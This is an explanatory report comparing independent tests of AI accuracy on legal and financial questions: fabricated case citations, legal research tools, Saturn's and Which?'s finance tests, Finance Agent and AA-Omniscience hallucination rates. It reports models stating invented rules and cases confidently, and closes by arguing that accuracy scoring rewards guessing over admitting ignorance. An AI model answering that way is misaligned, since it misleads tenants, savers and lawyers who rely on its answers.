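### Five kinds of error in one answer

Suppose a tenant in Ohio asks a chat model how to get a deposit back, and the model replies with six sentences, each citing a case. The cases and rules below are made up.

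| Sentence in the answer | What the tester finds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Under *Adams v. Reed*, landlords must return deposits within 30 days. | The case sets this rule | None |
| *Barker v. Lowe* applies the same rule to pet deposits. | No such case exists | Invented case |
| *Cole v. Hart* lets tenants claim interest. | The case is about shop leases and contains nothing on interest | Real case that doesn't support the point |
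| In *Dean v. Fox*, the court called late repayment "theft by delay". | The court criticised late repayment but never used those words | Misquotation |
| *Ellis v. Grant* requires tenants to ask in writing first. | A higher court overruled the case in 2022 | Overruled law |
| *Ford v. Hale* allows triple damages. | An Indiana court decided the case under Indiana law | Wrong jurisdiction |

A tester who counts only invented cases finds one faulty sentence in six, or 17%. Counting all five kinds of error gives five in six, or 83%. If the model had left out the sentence about *Barker v. Lowe*, the first tester would find no errors and pass the answer, although four of its five remaining sentences would still be wrong.

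Invented cases are also the easiest of these errors to catch, because the tester only has to look up a name. To catch the others, the tester has to read the decision and sometimes later decisions too. A grader who checks only the legal rule can miss a bad citation. If an Ohio statute did let tenants claim interest, the sentence "tenants can claim interest" would be true even if it wrongly cited *Cole v. Hart*.

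### Chat models without search

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested how accurately four chat models answered questions about American case law without looking anything up. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now long out of date. The team sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and asked 14 kinds of question about them, such as which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion and whether it upheld the lower court. The models answered more than 800,000 questions.

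For nine kinds of question, the team could compare the answers with existing records. It counted wrong answers as hallucinations, but not refusals to answer. The hallucination rate on these questions ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

The other five kinds of question, including those about a case's central holding (the legal rule it established), had no answer key. The team asked each of these questions twice, with the model set to vary its answers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was false. The answers contradicted each other on at least 63% of questions about central holdings.

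Dahl and colleagues treat such contradiction rates as lower bounds on error, since a model that repeats the same mistake never contradicts itself. The rates are lower bounds on the share of questions that drew at least one false answer, but not on the share of individual answers that were false. A contradictory pair may contain one true answer, so with 63% of pairs contradictory, as few as about 32% of individual answers may have been false.

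The rates are also a poor guide to how often a typical user would have encountered errors. The team spread its sample evenly over the years, so old and obscure cases were much more common in the test than they would be in most people's questions. The models did better on the most cited Supreme Court cases and worst on decisions of the district courts, where federal cases usually begin. This is a problem for people representing themselves, who often need the law of a local court.

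In a separate test, the team asked the models about dissents that judges had never written and about the year courts overruled cases that were still good law. Llama 2 looked best because it almost always rejected the premise, but it often did so by denying that a real case or judge existed, which is itself a factual error.

### Legal research tools with their own databases

By 2024, legal publishers were selling chatbots that searched the publishers' databases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them between March and May 2024. The team, which included several of the same researchers, registered its 202 questions publicly before testing, so it could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about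 cases and 22 contained a false premise.

The team counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support the claim. This included responses that relied on overruled law or on a case from the wrong jurisdiction. The team counted a response as incomplete if it failed to answer, or if it was correct but gave no citations for its main claims.

| Tool | Sources it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
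|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | Cases, statutes, regulations and legal commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | Cases, statutes, regulations and editors' notes on cases | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | Practical guides by the company's own lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it answered fewer questions. Its collection of guides was too narrow for many of them. Among complete responses, 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with 21% of Lexis+ AI's and 44% of Westlaw's.

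All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so legal sources probably helped. But the team also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have increased its errors.

The tools often hallucinated even when they had access to the right documents. Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. They found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. For example, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision on repaying victims of loan fraud, for the opposite of what the court had decided.

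A tool could state overruled law even when it had the newer case. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* that let police search a car for a driver's identity documents, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned that rule. A grader who checked only that *Lopez* existed and discussed such searches would have passed this answer.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The team suspects that the software removed citations flagged as bad law but left the sentences in place. If so, this safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted lawyers to the problem.

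Answer length also explains part of the gap between the two main tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, and errors were independent, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%, closing roughly half of the gap.

The researchers graded every response by hand. A second reviewer regraded 48 responses without seeing the original grades and matched them in 85% of cases (kappa 0.77). With 202 questions, the margins of error are about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six for Westlaw, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

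### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters told Law360 that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it wasn't built for and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for this work (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site, also called the comparison with LexisNexis unfair.

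The objection was sound, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first version of the study came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the tool it was supposed to improve on.

Thomson Reuters next argued that the study's questions were unrepresentative. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw, and that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers used it. Two lawyers had graded each result in those tests, with a more senior lawyer settling disagreements.

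Magesh and colleagues reply that they meant to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, not to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because those are the ones that need research, and they point out that only the vendors know what customers ask.

Unusual questions can't explain the whole result. Dahn doesn't name the types he had in mind, but the most likely are questions with false premises and questions about simple facts of cases, which make up 52 of the 202. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 67 questions, so even if it had failed on all 52, it would still have failed on about 15 of the other 150. That minimum of 10% would be compatible with Dahn's 90%, but the true rate on ordinary research questions was probably well above it, because the researchers found hallucinations in every category and the tools were most accurate on false premises.

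LexisNexis had a different dispute with the researchers, over definitions. It advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", promising only that the links lead to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. The link worked, so the answer was arguably consistent with the advertisement. LexisNexis publicised the study's first version, in which its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

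The range of 17% to 33% describes three products as they were in the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives that range as the rate at which legal research systems hallucinate.

### ChatGPT with web search against legal products

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published *VLAIR*, a report comparing ChatGPT with three specialist legal research products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms wrote 200 questions about American law, with model answers, and Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025. ChatGPT could search the open web, while the legal products mostly relied on their own databases. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI.

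Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, the quality of the cited authorities 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the human lawyers 69%. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points partly because their shorter answers left out details that the model answers included.

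ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for the authorities they cited. Specialist databases therefore seem to have improved the citations much more than the answers. ChatGPT cited better authorities than the legal products only on questions that needed the most recent information.

Graders gave each answer up to three points, and one with a minor error or omission could still get two. An accuracy score of 80% is an average of 2.4 points, so the share of answers with errors can differ from 20%. A product would score 80% if 80% of its answers earned three points and the rest none, but also if 40% earned three and 60% earned two. In the second case, as many as 60% of the answers could contain a factual error, or none could if all the faults were omissions.

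The scoring is also lenient on two of the five errors in the tenant's answer. A response that cited superseded law, or a case from a jurisdiction whose decisions weren't binding, could still get two of the three points for authority. Magesh and colleagues would have counted many such citations as hallucinations. The questions also came with instructions such as "Search California primary law", which gave the products fewer chances to choose the wrong jurisdiction.

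One question asked how many states required hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The law firm's reference answer was three as of March 2025, with a note that Colorado's law would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses after that date, when the count was out of date. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited only an article. None of the legal products found all three states or mentioned Colorado's repeal.

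The choice of products probably makes specialist tools look better than they are across the whole market. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, so the Vals report can't show whether the LexisNexis and Westlaw tools had improved since 2024. Vals AI discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

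Results on citations were less encouraging in HalluHard, a newer test released in 2026. In its legal part, about a third of the claims that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made with web search lacked proper support from the cited source. Both tests used models older than those OpenAI released in August 2026, so neither can be used to confirm that errors on legal prompts fell by close to 68%.

### Fabricated citations in court

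*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers court decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough for inclusion.

The list had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026, according to Charlotin's page. The vendor Vaquill AI reports that the page listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

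This tenfold increase doesn't show that models have become less accurate, because the count could rise even while every model's error rate falls. More people may be using AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to check citations. The list is also better known, so readers may report more cases to Charlotin.

Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI, so the 2,184 cases can't be converted into an error rate. They would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, or about 0.2% of a million. Both figures would leave out hallucinations that no court noticed or that lawyers caught before filing. Charlotin told NPR that he suspects there are "many, many, many more" cases than he has found.

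A single entry in Charlotin's list can cover several errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's request to dismiss an injury claim. Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake cases when challenged.

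The list also over-represents errors that courts can easily detect. A judge who can't find a cited case knows at once that something is wrong, but may never notice that a real one has been misrepresented. Fabricated citations were the most common error on the list up to mid-December 2025, according to an analysis in Social Science Space, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. In the Stanford-led test of research tools, by contrast, most of the published examples involved real cases that the tools had misread or misapplied.

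Most of the American cases on the list come from people without a lawyer, according to Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis for Stanford Law School, quoted in Willison (2025). These people may use AI more than lawyers do, or check its answers less. Most of the decisions don't identify the model, so the list can't be used to rank models by accuracy. Products from Westlaw and LexisNexis appear on it alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, which confirms that a legal database doesn't prevent these mistakes.

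## Independent tests in finance

People ask chat models two kinds of financial question. A saver might ask how much they can pay into a pension this year, while an analyst might ask how a company's profit margin changed between two annual reports. To answer the saver, a model needs the current tax rules and some facts about the saver. It can go wrong by leaving out a condition, using last year's limit or applying another country's rules. To answer the analyst, it needs company filings or market data, and it can go wrong by taking a number from the wrong year or using the wrong definition of profit.

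### Saturn's 57%

In September 2026 Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, found that popular chat models made mistakes on 57% of financial questions. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) covers 18 models and 121 questions about topics such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn put each question to each model five times and collected more than 10,000 answers. One of the models had been retired, so the 57% average covers the other 17.

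| Models and questions | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best model overall | 39% |
| All models, easiest questions | 46% |
| All models, hard questions | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), hard questions | 67% |

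The easiest questions tested general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. The hard ones had several parts, involved interacting tax rules and required exact figures. Some models failed these 99% of the time, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

The average also depends on which models Saturn chose. If it is a simple average, the rates for free and paid models imply that about ten of the 17 were free. Testing only paid models would have given an average of 49%.

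Saturn counted an answer as wrong unless it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Even a fairly reliable model can often fail this standard. If a question has six requirements and a model has an independent 87% chance of meeting each one, the model will pass 43% of the time, which was also the average pass rate in Saturn's test.

Randall gives the share of failures for four types of mistake. The last column below converts these into shares of all answers, assuming that Saturn put each failed answer in only one category.

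| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules and out-of-date guidance, both clear factual errors, account for about 5% of all answers. The "everything else" row probably includes many more such errors, since Saturn also found calculation mistakes, but it may also include missing risk warnings. If every answer in that row contained a factual error, the response-level error rate would be about 25%. It could be higher if some of the incomplete answers also contained false statements.

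Some of the errors could have been expensive. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. Gemini told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments wouldn't affect their credit score, and Claude invented a rule exempting graduates who move abroad from student loan repayments.

Neither Saturn's public summary nor Randall's article states whether the models could search the web, or whether people or a language model marked the answers. The small share of out-of-date guidance is consistent with the models having web search. But the British government has frozen several tax thresholds for years, so a model could also give those correctly without searching.

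Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. Its customers include more than 750 advice firms, and Chen reports that it has been pressing Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to regulate financial advice from AI. The figures may still be accurate, but Saturn chose both the questions and the requirements for passing. Chen also describes the findings as "independently corroborated" by more than a dozen news outlets, but those outlets reported the same study without repeating the test.

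### Consumer and academic tests

Which? put 40 questions to popular chatbots in late 2025. Copilot and ChatGPT gave advice that would have led savers to exceed the limit on payments into ISAs, Britain's tax-free savings accounts, according to Briefly's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice*. Meta's chatbot gave wrong information on claiming compensation for a delayed flight. Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder after a job went wrong. Which? said this could expose the customer to a claim for breach of contract. The investment writer Powell gives ChatGPT's accuracy as 64%, apparently in this test. If so, the score also covers non-financial questions, such as those about flights and builders.

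A newer Which? test covered only personal finance. Which? data journalist Josh Wilson describes it to Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* Wilson put 15 questions that people often search for to five chatbots, opening a fresh browser each time so that earlier questions couldn't affect the answers. Which?'s own experts in pensions, savings and other subjects gave each answer up to 20 points for accuracy and up to 20 for each of four other qualities, including clarity and usefulness.

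| Chatbot | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% |
| Copilot | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 58% |
| Perplexity | 58% |

ChatGPT's score of 58% means that its answers averaged 11.6 points out of 20, not that 42% of them were wrong. Because the test had only 15 questions, two very poor answers could account for the whole gap between ChatGPT and Gemini.

The chatbots did well on questions with stable, easy-to-find answers, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is. They did badly on the best current savings rates, which can change within weeks, and some recommended accounts that didn't exist.

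Wilson also asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, deliberately without mentioning Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the American rule could fail to declare an illness and not be covered for it.

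The chatbots cited government websites alongside Reddit threads, YouTube videos and Instagram posts. Some of the companies told Which? that they got different answers when they tried the same questions, so one answer per question is limited evidence of a chatbot's accuracy.

In an older test, the broker comparison site Investing in the Web had industry experts assess ChatGPT's answers to financial questions. Davis (2025), in *‘Well-Recognized Issues’*, reported that 35% were wrong or misleading. DIY Investor's *ChatGPT should not be trusted with financial advice* splits that figure into 29% that were incomplete or misleading and 6% that were entirely wrong. The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether incomplete or misleading answers count as errors.

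Academic researchers have also simulated what happens to people who follow chatbots' financial advice. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for spending and investment advice. The simulation followed people acting on the answers from age 22 to 89. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, apparently about the same study, reports that the advice would have left people with more savings overall. But after a job loss, the AI recommended spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh, and didn't suggest using emergency savings. A fact check could miss this problem, and it could also flag a wrong tax threshold in advice that would still leave someone better off.

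Chen reports that in October 2026 the FCA called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers to financial guidance. FCA research that year found that one in five British adults was comfortable with AI making financial decisions for them, according to the Arabic article *Most Financial Advice from AI Is “Wrong”* (Shibli, 2026).

### From FinanceBench to Finance Agent

In 2023, the AI testing company Patronus AI and others released FinanceBench, an early standard test for professional questions. It has 10,231 questions about listed companies, each with an answer and the supporting passage from a filing. In the original experiments, GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system answered incorrectly or declined to answer 81% of a sample of 150 questions.

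Later results on FinanceBench depended heavily on how well a product could find the right document. Fintool's *An AI Just Outperformed Wall Street Analysts on SEC Filings* gives a score of 98% for Fintool's own product, which has a specialised search engine for company filings, and 31% for GPT-4o with internet search. This is an advertisement, but other tests also suggest that finding the right information matters. University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* describes a test of 2,878 questions on 480 annual reports, where models interpreted information well but were poor at finding it. The data company Daloopa asked chatbots for 500 individual figures. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the exact number 91.6% of the time when connected to Daloopa's database, while general chatbots with web search often failed to do so.

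Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) is a harder and more current test of junior analysts' work. Version 2 has 927 questions, and the published scores are based on the 450 that are private. Each model gets two hours per question and six tools, including a search of American company filings, a web search and a calculator. Three language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the answers. Using three graders should make mistakes like those of the LLM Pro Finance Suite's grader less likely.

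The graders score each answer against a list of weighted checks for that question. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that the answer must get right. Suppose a question has a ratio worth five points, its inputs worth three and an explanation worth two, with the ratio as the dealbreaker. An answer with the right ratio and inputs but no explanation scores 80%. An answer with the wrong ratio scores zero, even if the rest is right.

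Vals AI replaced version 2 with version 2.1 in autumn 2026. The November scores below come from Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*.

| Model | Version 2, 29 October | Version 2.1, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not tested | 69.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Not tested | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.4% | 65.8% |
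| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not tested | 60.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% |

Changing the test raised Opus 5.5's score by nine points and moved it from below Gemini 3.8 Flash to above it. GPT-6.2 Astra's November score was seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra's October score, but on the same version of the test the gain is 0.3 points.

Scores also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On version 2, the top score was 84.8% for analysing company earnings but only 34.5% for building financial models, which need many linked calculations.

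Vals AI also publishes an all-pass score, which requires an answer to satisfy every check, much as in Saturn's test. The company reports the highest all-pass score on version 2 as 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another. By either figure, the best model failed at least one check in more than 40% of its answers.

### A correct figure from the wrong year

One sample question concerns Centene, an American health insurer. American rules require insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, or pay rebates. The share they spend is called the medical loss ratio. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from a sample answer that passed all of Vals AI's checks. The two faulty calculations show the results a model would get by combining those amounts wrongly.

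| Calculation | Medical loss ratio | Above 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 costs ÷ 2025 premiums: 157,702 ÷ 171,556 | 91.9% | Yes |
| **Wrong year:** 2020 costs ÷ 2025 premiums: 86,264 ÷ 171,556 | 50.3% | No |
| 2020 costs ÷ 2020 premiums: 86,264 ÷ 100,055 | 86.2% | Yes |
| **Wrong revenue:** 2020 costs ÷ 2020 premiums and service revenue: 86,264 ÷ 103,800 | 83.1% | No |

The wrong-year calculation divides two genuine amounts correctly, but the resulting ratio is wrong for both years. A model that used this ratio would produce the false claim that Centene had spent barely half of its premiums on care. A grader who checked only that both amounts appear in Centene's filings would miss the error, which lies in the missing or mismatched year.

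An analyst would probably notice that 50.3% is implausible. The last calculation is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. All its figures come from 2020, but the model added revenue from services to the premiums, which pushed the ratio below 85%.

Even the correct ratios don't fully settle whether Centene had to pay rebates, because insurers apply the rule to separate plans and states, not to the whole company. The sample answer is "no" for Centene as a whole, with a note that it had recorded $294 million in rebates due on some plans at the end of 2025. Vals AI aims for questions with one unambiguous answer, but an analyst could reasonably answer this one "yes".

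### How 57% and a two-thirds reduction can both be right

Saturn's 57% is the share of answers that failed in one test, while OpenAI's 62% and 68% are reductions from an older model's rate. The figures also measure different things. In the invented example below, two models answer the same 100 questions.

| Result | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual error | 15 | 5 | 67% |
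| Answers with no factual error but something missing | 50 | 52 | None |
| All answers that fail an all-pass test | 65 | 57 | 12% |

The new model makes factual errors in 67% fewer answers but still fails 57% of the time. Two of the answers it corrected are still incomplete, so they move from the first row to the second. OpenAI could accurately report the 67% reduction and Saturn the 57% failure rate.

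Luna's results confirm that the two companies can't have measured the same thing on equally hard prompts. A 62% reduction leaves at most 38% of responses with a factual error, even if the old model made one in every response, but Luna failed 56% of the time in Saturn's test. Saturn's stricter marking can explain the gap, as can harder questions, a different version of Luna or a lack of web access.

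Finance Agent scores also reflect more than factual errors, and the gain there was much smaller. On version 2, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.8%, so the share of credit lost fell by only about 4%. These are not the chat versions that OpenAI compared in August, and the questions are very different from what most ChatGPT users ask. A direct check of the 68% figure on personal finance would give Saturn's 121 questions to GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of Sol, with the same web access, and count only answers that contain a false statement.

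## What independent benchmarks show across model generations

Most independent tests in medicine, law and finance compare models only once, and few testers repeat the same questions on the next generation. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to a continuous record. The company has run it on new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others since November 2025. Its six fields include health, law and business.

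### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. The team tested them on several companies' models to make sure they were hard. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision, and another asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Few people would ask a chatbot either question, but each has one short answer, which leaves the grader much less to interpret than a long answer would.

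Models answer from memory, without documents or web search, as in the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and states that admitting they don't know, or that they need more context or tools, is better than answering incorrectly. A language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each reply normally contains one claim, so the share of incorrect replies is both a claim-level and a response-level error rate.

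Artificial Analysis reports three figures for each model:

Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It therefore shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one, and it can be very high even for a model that is usually right. To find the share of all questions that a model got wrong, multiply:

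Wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' September review of GPT-6 Astra (2026) reported hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra's accuracy was 63%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Sol's was 59%. Because the hallucination rate covers only questions a model did not answer correctly, Sol answered about 38% of all questions wrongly (0.41 × 0.92) and Astra about 19% (0.37 × 0.51). Reading the 92% as Sol's share of wrong answers would overstate that share more than twofold.

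### Knowing more and answering less

The next table shows the same calculation for the original version of the test. "Neither" combines abstentions with partially correct answers. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% |
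| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% |

The results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for GPT-5.4 come from the news site Aigazine. Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers is calculated from its accuracy of 67% and net score of 43 in a September snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

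From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models made fewer errors only because they answered more questions correctly. Accuracy rose by 20 points, while the share of questions they left unanswered or half-answered fell from 12% to 3%. By the summer of 2026, when Sol couldn't answer a question correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Astra broke that pattern. If it had kept Sol's hallucination rate, its extra knowledge alone would have lowered wrong answers from 38% to 34%. The other 15 points of the fall came from giving fewer wrong answers to questions it couldn't get right. If the calculation is done in the opposite order, knowledge accounts for only about two points. At least four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer more often.

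By contrast, the hallucination rates of Anthropic's models rose. In November 2025 they were the lowest on the leaderboard, at 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for Opus 4.1, but Fable 5.1's works out at about 73%. Fable 5.1 still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.1 because it answers far more questions correctly, but it abstains far less. Its net score is 43, compared with 4.8 for Opus 4.1. The newsletter writer Doroshenko listed a net score of 26 for Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

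Google's models showed the sharpest change. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), put Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate at more than three times Haiku's, which means above 78%. Gemini 4 Argon's was 15%. But Argon's share of correct answers was also five percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon may have known less, or it may have declined some questions it would have got right, and the totals don't show which. A lawyer using Argon for questions like these would see few wrong answers but would get no full answer to about two questions in five.

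The rise in accuracy since 2025 may be somewhat exaggerated, because Jackson and colleagues used the results of models available at the time to make the set difficult.

### Version 1.1 and Gemini 4

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that no longer separated models because they had become too easy. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, added new ones, and changed the grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in its announcement that models scored two points lower on average than before, but it warns in its methodology that the two versions aren't directly comparable.

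Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% under version 1.1 of the benchmark, while Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A model that seldom guesses gives wrong answers mainly when it is confident, and some of Argon's "errors" may have been mistakes in the answer key that version 1.1 corrected. The change of grader could also have lowered the rate. Grader bias toward models from the same family is unlikely to explain the drop, since Argon did better after an OpenAI model replaced a Google model as the grader.

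| Model (version 1.1) | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The first three rows draw on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the Fable 5.2 row draws on its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some of the shares for the two Claude models are calculated from the net score.

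Carbon more than recovered the accuracy that Argon had lost. It gave ten more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon and about two or three more wrong ones. For most purposes the extra correct answers outweigh the extra wrong ones, although Carbon's hallucination rate nearly tripled, from 4% to 11%.

The hallucination rate is more clearly misleading for Fable 5.2. Its rate works out to about 57%, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5, yet it gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. The lowest hallucination rate in the September snapshot was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

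News reports don't always explain the denominator of a hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon hallucinates at 4.2% "on factual questions". That figure is a share of the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss puts Carbon among models that answer at least 45% correctly, so its wrong answers can't exceed about 2.3% of the total. Artificial Analysis lists 4% for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at high, so the setting matters nearly as much as the model.

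### Health, law and business

The benchmark's published results are much less detailed for individual fields. In November 2025 Opus 4.1 had the highest net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and xAI's Grok 4 in health, so the best model overall wasn't the best choice for every subject. Since then Artificial Analysis has continued to show field results as a chart coloured from the worst model to the best, without printed numbers. A model's colour can change because the models it is compared with have changed, even if its own score hasn't. Outsiders can't calculate from the chart whether Astra's wrong answers halved in law or fell mostly in software engineering, another of the six fields.

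Scores for finer divisions would be imprecise anyway. The 3,000 questions cover 42 topics, an average of about 71 each, and an accuracy near 50% on 71 questions has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. The questions are also all in English, and many of their sources are from the United States and Britain, so a good result in law is weak evidence that a model is accurate about tenancy rules in India.

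### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

Factual tests usually give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the time limit for a legal claim being two years. By that estimate, answering "two years" earns 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore keep selecting ones that guess.

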